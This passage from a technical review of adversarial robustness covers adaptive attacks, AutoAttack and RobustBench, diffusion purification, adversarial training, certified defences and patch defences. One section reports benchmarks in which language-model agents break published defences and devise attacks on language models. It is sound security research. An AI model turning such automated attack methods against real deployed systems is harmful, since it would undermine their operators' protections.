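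By 2020 most designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences, but often not well. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences and circumvented all of them, although the designers had tried to test each one with adaptive attacks. Some of the strategies worked on several defences, but none would have worked on all thirteen. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated and always need tuning to the defence.

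### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein addressed a more basic problem. Many defences failed because of ordinary mistakes in testing, such as a poor step size or an unsuitable loss, and a fixed set of good attacks could catch these without any tuning. AutoAttack combines four:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, aiming for any wrong class.
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on logits, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
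- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Like DeepFool, it uses a linear approximation of the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries per image.

The loss in the second attack is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its simpler, untargeted form it is

DLR = −(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

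Suppose the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct. The loss is −2/5 = −0.4. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, as distillation roughly does, the loss is −200/500, which is still −0.4. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss does change with the scale of the logits, so extreme scaling could in principle still interfere with attacks that use it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those 13. For the other model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the reported figure, which had required 180 restarts of PGD.

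The four attacks are useful together because each can fail badly alone. On one CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.48% with cross-entropy loss but reduced it to zero with the logit-based loss. On another, FAB failed on every image, leaving accuracy at 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44% and all four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. The networks' designers had reported robust accuracies of 31.4% and 52.4%, respectively.

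To test randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step of the attack. In seven of their nine tests of these defences, accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the reported figure.

AutoAttack's fixed settings make it harder for designers to run a weak attack on their own defence, whether by accident or on purpose, and make results from different papers comparable. But designers can build a defence that happens to resist its four attacks and little else. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, notes that a later attack was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

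RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Hein and other researchers launched in 2020, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Every entry in a category is tested on the same dataset with the same perturbation budget, such as 8/255 under L∞ on CIFAR-10. To enter, a model must have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere, always give the same output for the same image, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These requirements exclude most of the mechanisms that had misled designers in 2018. If a stronger attack later lowers an entry's accuracy, the leaderboard can show the lower figure.

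The rules don't exclude every form of masking. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and loss weighting.

### Purification with diffusion models

Many purification defences fall outside RobustBench's rules because they are randomised. The best-known recent ones use diffusion models, the networks behind many image generators, which learn to turn noise into pictures step by step. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed adding enough random noise to an image to mask an adversarial perturbation, then removing the noise with a diffusion model before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't need to know the attack in advance.

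This design combines two of the obstacles from 2018, since it is random and runs a network many times in a row. BPDA is also less effective here than it was against PixelDefend. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the effects of different purifiers on clean images. Blurring and JPEG compression leave an image nearly unchanged, so an attacker can ignore them on the backward pass. Diffusion purifiers change the image's structure even when there is nothing to remove, so ignoring them is a poor approximation. The paper also finds that purification rarely restores the original image and more often suppresses the perturbation or redirects its effect.

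An attack that fails merely because gradients are difficult to compute isn't evidence of robustness, as *Keep It Real* (2025) points out. Researchers re-evaluated diffusion purifiers in 2023 and again in 2025. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that earlier tests had backpropagated incorrectly through the diffusion steps and had purified each image only once. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the apparent robustness collapsed. A second group independently reached the same conclusion with a system called DiffHammer.

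The number of draws matters because an attacker may be able to submit the same image again. If each purification has a 20% chance of leading to a wrong label, accuracy measured with a single trial would be about 80%, but the chance of at least one error in ten trials is 89%. Purifying the image several times and taking the most common label would help in this example, but Kassis and colleagues broke majority-vote versions as well.

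Researchers continue to propose new diffusion purifiers, such as *NADD* (2026). These purifiers also take a lot of compute to run, since each image needs many passes through a large network.

### AI agents that break defences

Breaking a defence takes an expert's time, but the result is easy to check by running the altered images through the defended model and counting the errors. This makes breaking defences a convenient test for AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) gave language models the code of published defences and asked them to produce working attacks.

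The benchmark has 75 defences: 51 are research code for real defences, and 24 come from a Google self-study course that reimplements published defences as simply as possible. The agent receives the code, 1,000 images and a perturbation limit, usually 8/255 under L∞. A defence counts as broken if the agent reduces its accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. Carlini and colleagues had the agent work in four stages: get the model to run, make it differentiable, try a single FGSM step, and extend that to an iterative attack.

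| Agent | Exercise-like defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |

The two Claude models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real defences. The exercises contain the same kinds of defence in cleaner code, so much of the difference probably comes from the code. In the first round of tests, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. In the other, more familiar failures, the agents did not find a way around a gradient that existed but was useless.

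Some of the defences already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training. This seems to have mattered little, since giving an agent the paper describing the break did not noticeably improve its results. Beating a defence in the benchmark also doesn't prove that the defence itself is broken, because some implementations were simplified or used suboptimal settings.

These results are from mid-2025, and agents have since become far more capable, so 37% is probably well below what current ones could achieve. In March 2026 the project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The nearest newer evidence, from *Claudini* (2026), is about attacks on language models. Its agents repeatedly proposed, ran and revised attack algorithms, and produced new ones that beat more than 30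 existing methods. When Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, automation meant a fixed procedure like AutoAttack. An agent that reads a defence's code and revises its attack after each failure works much more like the human experts who broke the thirteen defences.

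## Adversarial training and what it costs

Of the defences that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined in 2018, the one that held up best trains a network on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues write the aim of this training as

min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the worst-case loss on each image. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the average of this worst-case loss over all images. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the network.

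### One training step

For their CIFAR-10 network, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues repeated these steps:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 against the network's current weights.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, pair them with the correct labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
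4. Move the weights a small step against that gradient.

The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. One random start per image is enough, since each image gets a new one in every epoch. The attack accounts for most of the computation. With the ten PGD steps now common, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

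Logistic regression shows what this training does to the weights, because there a single FGSM step solves the inner problem exactly. With the score s = w·x + b and labels of 1 and −1, the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + e^(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − ys))

Suppose one input averages 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other. Ordinary training gives it a positive weight, since each unit of weight raises ys by 0.02 on average. An attacker with ε = 0.03 can lower ys by 0.03 per unit of that weight, so adversarial training pushes the weight back towards zero. A penalty on large weights would also shrink it, but would continue to do so no matter how well the model separated the classes. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, while a weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network with over 5% error on its training images.

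### Danskin's theorem

The third step treats the perturbation as a constant, although changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Goodfellow and colleagues saw this as a limitation, because the gradient doesn't account for how the attacker will react to the new weights. Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient is still correct if the perturbation exactly maximises the loss. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any permitted δ can produce at weights θ. If exactly one perturbation δ* produces that loss, and the loss varies smoothly with the weights, then the gradient of φ equals the gradient of the loss with δ held at δ*.

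For example, let the loss be θδ − δ²/2. The worst δ equals θ, so the worst-case loss φ is θ²/2, which has a slope of 3 at θ = 3. With δ fixed at 3, the loss is 3θ − 4.5, which has the same slope.

Real networks don't meet these conditions. ReLUs make the loss non-differentiable at some points, though training almost never lands exactly on one, and PGD finds only a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where that local maximum is the highest point, but this covers only an attacker who stays in that region.

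Ties are a more serious problem. Suppose two perturbations have losses 1 + θ and 1 − θ, which tie at θ = 0. A step to θ = −0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second to 1.1, so the worst-case loss rises. Mądry and colleagues claim that a step against the gradient at any of the worst perturbations lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that a step in the opposite direction raises it, which doesn't imply their claim when there are ties. Near-ties are probably common, since PGD finds many maxima of similar height. The case for the method therefore rests mainly on their experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

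### From one-step attacks to PGD

Szegedy's group had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data in 2013, but computing them with L-BFGS was too slow for large experiments. FGSM made them fast enough to compute at that scale. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on MNIST with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM examples, recomputing the examples as the weights changed. This cut the network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% on the adversarial examples it misclassified.

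This resistance didn't extend to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with a budget of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, which suggests a flaw in the training. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label and can produce only a narrow range of patterns, so the network can learn to read the label from the pattern. The network had no defence against the different patterns that PGD produces. The problem is less severe at small perturbation budgets, because the loss is often nearly linear there and FGSM finds much the same examples as PGD.

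On MNIST, PGD training kept accuracy above 89% under the strongest attack in the original tests, at ε = 0.3. The network resisted attacks by comparing every pixel with a threshold in its first layer, where only 3 of the 32 filters did anything and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Changes to a pixel that stays below the threshold have no effect, which works well for digits that are nearly black and white. But when Mądry and colleagues built such thresholds into a network by hand and trained it normally, PGD fooled it on every test image. Colour photographs offer no comparable shortcut, which may be part of the reason accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only half as high.

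PGD training also requires larger networks. Very small networks that could learn to classify MNIST digits with ordinary training assigned every image to the same class under PGD training.

### Cheaper training and its sudden collapse

Several groups tried to avoid the computation that a multi-step attack requires. One backpropagation pass can give the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so in 2019 Ali Shafahi and colleagues updated the weights and the perturbation together, training on each batch several times in a row. In 2020 Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed that even FGSM can work if it starts from a random point within the budget.

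Both the original FGSM training and this improved version can fail abruptly. Within a short stretch of training, accuracy under PGD drops to almost nothing, while accuracy under the one-step attack stays high. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting: the network has learned to defeat the particular attack used in training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives results under AutoAttack for four one-step methods on CIFAR-10, each trained at two budgets:

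| Training attack | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.86% | 61.58% | 84.89% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with a random start | 86.58% | 54.85% | 80.14% | 35.77% |
| FGSM with stronger noise | 86.34% | 59.81% | 74.73% | 41.65% |
| One step based on another norm | 85.71% | 62.12% | 79.81% | 42.43% |

Plain FGSM training is nearly the best of the four at 4/255 but provides no robustness at 8/255. Its clean accuracy at 8/255 is the highest of the four, so anyone who checked only clean accuracy would have picked the one network that wasn't robust. At the largest budget tested, training with a random start also failed, and robust accuracy fell to zero.

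### The TRADES loss

PGD training asks for the correct label on every attacked image, even if the network is unsure about the clean one. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups: images that the network gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each group:

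minimise J(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. In the second, D measures how far the network's probabilities for the attacked image x′ are from its probabilities for x. If the network gives a blurry cat a 60% probability of being a cat, PGD training pushes that probability toward 100% under attack, while the second term of TRADES only penalizes moving away from 60%. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at x itself both the difference and its gradient are zero.

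The weight β controls the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. With a small network on CIFAR-10, raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased accuracy under PGD by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 6 more points under PGD and reduced clean accuracy by another 5. With a larger network and β = 6, Zhang and colleagues reached 56.61% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry's group. Zhang's network had lower clean accuracy, at 84.92% compared with 87.30%.

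### Robust overfitting and the need for more data

A network trained on PGD examples can also overfit in a slower way. In 2020 Rice, Wong and Kolter found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training, soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The network is memorising how to handle attacks on the images it has seen. They reported that stopping at the peak could match the gains from nearly all earlier improvements to adversarial training, including TRADES. Other work attributes this overfitting to the usual training labels, which assign 100% probability to one class. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that replaces these labels with softer ones produced by the network itself.

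Even the best networks are much more accurate on training images than on test images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reports that a leading CIFAR-10 model correctly classified 99.15% of clean training images and 93.27% of clean test images. Under the Auto-PGD attack, these figures fell to 93.44% and 73.87%, widening the gap from about 6 points to almost 20.

More images are the obvious remedy, and TRADES can use unlabelled ones because its second term needs no label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with self-training: an ordinary network labels the extra images, and the robust network learns to reproduce those labels with and without an attack. From 2021, researchers also trained on synthetic images from generative models, especially diffusion models, which can produce as many new CIFAR-10-style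 images as researchers have the computing power to train on.

The effect shows in the best scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack. The entry for 2019 comes from RobustBench, and the one for 2020 from a copy of its leaderboard in Talluri's review:

| Year | Main change | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Much larger network, extra photographs | 65.87% |
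| 2023 | Up to 50 million synthetic images | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | 73.71% |
| 2024 | Added filter inside the trained network | 75.28% |

Better training methods such as TRADES also raised robust accuracy without extra images. Plain PGD training still gives low robust accuracy. Gonçalves and colleagues applied it to a small standard network in 2026 and got 44.28%, almost the same as for the larger network from 2017. Adding a small module that rescales the network's activations raised robust accuracy to 47.28%.

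### Scaling laws and images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far more data and larger networks could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is the loss that remains however large they get. Lower-quality synthetic images make both B and E larger.

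According to the formula, the record network of 2023 was too big for its training data. A network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained on more images with the same computation, scored 71.59%, about a point above the 2023 record. The largest run used 500 million samples and reached the 73.71% in the table, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A network trained only on synthetic images scored 71.7%, though the image generators had been trained on CIFAR-10.

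According to the same formula, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The study's largest run used on the order of 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across a factor of about a billion and could be far off.

To find out where the remaining errors come from, Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and OpenAI's GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network, because the attack had turned the picture into a recognisable object of another class. The rest no longer showed anything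 clearly. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

If people would get all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The agreement is suggestive, but the sample was only three colleagues. Judging by the figures, they also misread more than a tenth of these 2,629 pictures before any attack, so part of the shortfall comes from CIFAR-10's images being tiny and blurry. Still, the result weakens the assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes what a picture shows. It fails mostly for robust networks, because fooling them takes changes that also look meaningful to people.

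### The record since 2024

The last row of the table shows Amini and colleagues' modification of Bartoldson's network. It needs no further training and, before each activation function, replaces values close to their channel's average with the average itself, on the theory that these small variations carry little information about the picture but an attacker can exploit them. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.05 points.

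The modification also sets the gradient to zero wherever it replaces a value. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that this masks gradients, but they report that the gain also appears under black-box attacks and that adaptive attacks remove only a small part of it. The underlying network was already robust, so at most the final 1.6-point gain is in doubt.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that this was still RobustBench's strongest CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 in July 2026, and that the leaderboard's newest entry dated from 2024. Two papers from around the same time report higher robust accuracy under their own tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) replaces the last layer of Bartoldson's network with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. This raises robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowers clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The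 typical features depend partly on the other images in the same batch, and the new layer obfuscates gradients, so Wang had to design a special attack to test it.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% accuracy under attack without adversarial training. Its network is randomised, so it was tested with the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences. Such defences have often proved weaker than reported when other researchers attacked them. Neither result is directly comparable with the leaderboard's 75.28%.

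### Lost accuracy on ordinary images

Papers on robust networks usually give clean accuracy but not what an ordinary network would achieve. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 models on RobustBench. CIFAR-100 has pictures like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Points below best ordinary model | Points below similar architecture |
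|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 |

The last column better estimates how much accuracy is lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also have better designs and often more training data. The estimate is approximate because, for about half the models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture and used a related one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches changes the CIFAR-100 figure most, from 17.47 to 13.96 points.

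The averages include many old models, and newer ones lose less clean accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 are on average 5.85 points behind the best ordinary model. The most robust one still gets 6.4% of clean images wrong, about thirteen times the best ordinary model's 0.5%. On ImageNet the ten most robust models trail by 13 points, and on CIFAR-100 by 21.

### Other norms and budgets

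Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks of Mądry's group did at least as well against changes smaller than the training budget as at the budget itself, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply just above its budget of 0.3. This fits the MNIST network's threshold filters, which work only while a change is too small to push a dark pixel over the threshold. The network also seemed to resist large L2 changes, but these filters give a zero gradient for many pixels, so the PGD attack in that test may have been too weak.

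The difference is largest for attacks that change a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) lets the attacker alter 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Under this attack, one robust model trained against L∞ changes kept 7.4% accuracy, and one trained against L2 changes kept 6.2%. A smaller network trained against sparse changes kept 31.9%. Talluri found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points between norms for ten leaderboard models trained against L∞ attacks.

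### Robust encoders for vision-language models

Training a large vision-language model adversarially from the start would multiply the already large amount of compute required. Most researchers therefore start with a trained image encoder, such as CLIP's, and train only that part further. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its features with those of short texts such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closest. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses PGD to attack this comparison and updates the encoder so that attacked ImageNet pictures still match the text for their correct class. At a budget of 1/255, average robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 datasets not used in training.

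TeCoA changes the encoder's features, however, and a language model that learned to read the old features then works less well. FARE, by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), avoids much of this by using the original encoder as the target:

minimise, over the new encoder E, max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

E₀ is the original encoder with its weights frozen. The training needs no labels or texts. It directly counters attacks that move an image's features towards those of another image, because it trains the encoder to keep the attacked image's features near their original position. Since clean images also keep roughly their old features, developers can put the new encoder into an existing model such as LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues trained with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Their encoder lost some performance on clean images, but less than TeCoA's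 did.

In 2025, Zeyu Wang and colleagues took a more compute-intensive approach in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a CLIP-style model adversarially from scratch on web-scale data, then used adversarial examples again when they taught the combined model to follow instructions. Robust accuracy on ImageNet was about 20 points higher than that of earlier robust CLIP models, which suggests that brief fine-tuning can't replace robust training on a large dataset. All these encoders were trained on faint changes spread over the whole image, and robustness to those changes doesn't guarantee robustness to a printed patch.

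## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

A network that withstands known attacks may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate rules this out for a single image, because it is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's prediction. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of a perturbation that an attack missed. They ran 200 steps of PGD from 10 random starts on a picture of an 8, with ε = 0.1, and a small network still classified the picture correctly. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same budget that made the network label it a 2.

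Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists at the stated budget. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model can therefore have a certificate for an image that it confidently misclassifies.

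### Interval bounds and exact verification

Interval bound propagation (IBP) works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each neuron can take. Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and ε is 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The network has two neurons, and the correct class leads by a margin m:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

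m = h₁ + h₂ − 0.7

IBP passes the centre of each range through the layer as usual and multiplies the half-widths by the absolute values of the weights. For h₁ the centre is 0.2 and the half-width is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4. For h₂ the centre is 1.0 and the half-width is again 0.2, so h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The margin is therefore at least 0 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, and because this is positive, the prediction is certified.

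If the constant were 0.9 instead of 0.7, the lower bound would be −0.1 and IBP would give no certificate, even though the true margin would never fall below 0.1. The first neuron reaches 0 only when x₂ is 0.5, and the second reaches 0.8 only when x₂ is 0.3. IBP bounds each neuron separately, so it combines two worst cases that can't occur together.

For an ordinary network, such errors can make the bounds too loose to be useful. Gowal's group therefore trained networks to have tight bounds. Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so it is practical at every training step. Their loss combines ordinary cross-entropy with the cross-entropy of an imagined worst case, in which the correct class has its lowest possible logit and every other class has its highest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this gave a certified accuracy of 32.04%. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by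 64 pixels, it gave 6.13% at only 1/255.

The CIFAR-10 figure has risen little since. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) lists an IBP network with 35.3% certified accuracy at 8/255. The same network kept 35.4% accuracy under an attack, so the bounds were almost exact. The network itself is weak, with a clean accuracy of only 48.9%. The best adversarially trained network keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, though there is no proof that it would do so against other attacks.

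Tighter methods account for how neurons depend on one another. Convex relaxations replace each ReLU with a simple region that contains its graph, and an optimiser finds the lowest margin within those regions. This is slower than IBP and can still underestimate the margin. Exact verification avoids this error by splitting every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative into two cases, on and off. Thirty such neurons have about a billion combinations. A good solver can rule out many at once, but the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Gowal's group allowed a commercial solver ten minutes per image before falling back on a relaxation.

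### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take any classifier f and build a new one from it, the smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f is most likely to give to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely class, and pB the probability of the second most likely. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance R of x, where

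R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and a perturbation δ moves the whole cloud. Suppose there are two classes and f classifies 99% of the cloud correctly. In the worst case, the remaining 1% all lies in the direction of the move, behind a flat boundary at a right angle to δ. That boundary is 2.33σ from x, or 1.16 when σ = 0.5. As long as the cloud moves less than this distance, its centre stays on the correct side, and so does more than half of the cloud. The formula can't guarantee a larger radius without more information about f, because a classifier with this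 flat boundary would fail just beyond R. Earlier proofs for the same construction, the first of which used tools from differential privacy, gave smaller radii.

The proof assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a network of any size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have also applied it to reinforcement-learning policies. The random defences that failed in 2018 had no such proof. Attackers defeated them by averaging gradients over the noise. Doing the same here amounts to attacking g directly, which the theorem already covers.

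A radius of 1.16 is small for a photograph. It allows a change of about 0.76 of a brightness step per value when spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image. The noise is far larger, at about 127 steps for σ = 0.5. An ordinary classifier is not trained on images this noisy, so Cohen's group trained f on them.

### Sampling and abstaining

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen's procedure relies on sampling. It runs f on 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the leading class, then on 100,000 more to find a value that pA almost certainly exceeds. It uses 1 minus that value as the upper bound on pB. If the value is one half or less, the procedure abstains. Otherwise it returns a label and a radius, with at most a 0.1% chance that the radius is too large.

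The number of samples limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on pA is only about 0.99993, which gives a maximum radius of 3.8σ. A larger σ raises this limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise.

Predicting a label without a certificate takes far fewer copies. The procedure abstains if the leading class isn't clearly ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention with a perturbation slightly shorter than R, which can bring the top two classes almost level without changing g's label.

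### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Training on noise lowers accuracy on clean images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) avoids such training by putting a public diffusion model in front of a public classifier, as in diffusion purification. It treats the two networks together as the classifier f, so Cohen's theorem applies to the vote over many noisy copies. The diffusion model denoises each copy in one step instead of hundreds. This is faster and keeps the picture closer to the original, because the full process tends to add details that were not there.

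With heavy noise, even one step can produce features of the wrong class. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, prepare the classifier for such mistakes. They use a gradient step to find noise that makes the denoised picture especially misleading, then train the classifier further on that picture. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet for the best σ at each radius:

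| L2 radius | Smoothing, 2019 | With a diffusion denoiser, 2022 | With further training on hard noise, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 71.1% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 54.3% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 38.1% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 29.5% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 13.1% | 29% |

The last column comes from only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by almost 10 points. Not all of the gain comes from the hard noise. When Hedayatnia and colleagues trained the same classifier on ordinary denoised pictures, it reached 59% at radius 1.0 and 49% at 1.5. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which also combines smoothing with a diffusion model, had already reported 53.0% at radius 1.5. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) chose the noise level separately for each image and reported relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

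### Voting and masking against patches

A certificate for small L2 changes does not protect against a patch, but a patch covers only a limited area of the image, and a defender can prevent that area from determining the label.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, classify an image many times, each time from a small part of it such as a narrow vertical band, and choose the class with the most votes. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 band positions if bands can wrap around the edge. A patch of width p touches at most p + s − 1 bands of width s. For example, a square patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the image and touches at most 50 bands of width 19. At worst, each of these bands switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, so the patch can't overturn a lead of more than 100 votes. The defence classifies every band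 rather than a random sample, so the guarantee doesn't depend on chance. However, each band shows less than a tenth of the image, and *Filtered-ViT* (2025) notes that such methods often reduce accuracy on clean images.

*PatchCleanser* instead covers parts of the image with masks, and it works with any classifier. The masks are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them hides any patch up to a chosen size. For a 32-pixel patch, a 64-pixel mask moved in steps of 33 pixels is enough, which gives 36 positions. The defence then works as follows:

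1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that produced a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn.
3. If a minority label survives all these second masks, return it. Otherwise return the majority label.

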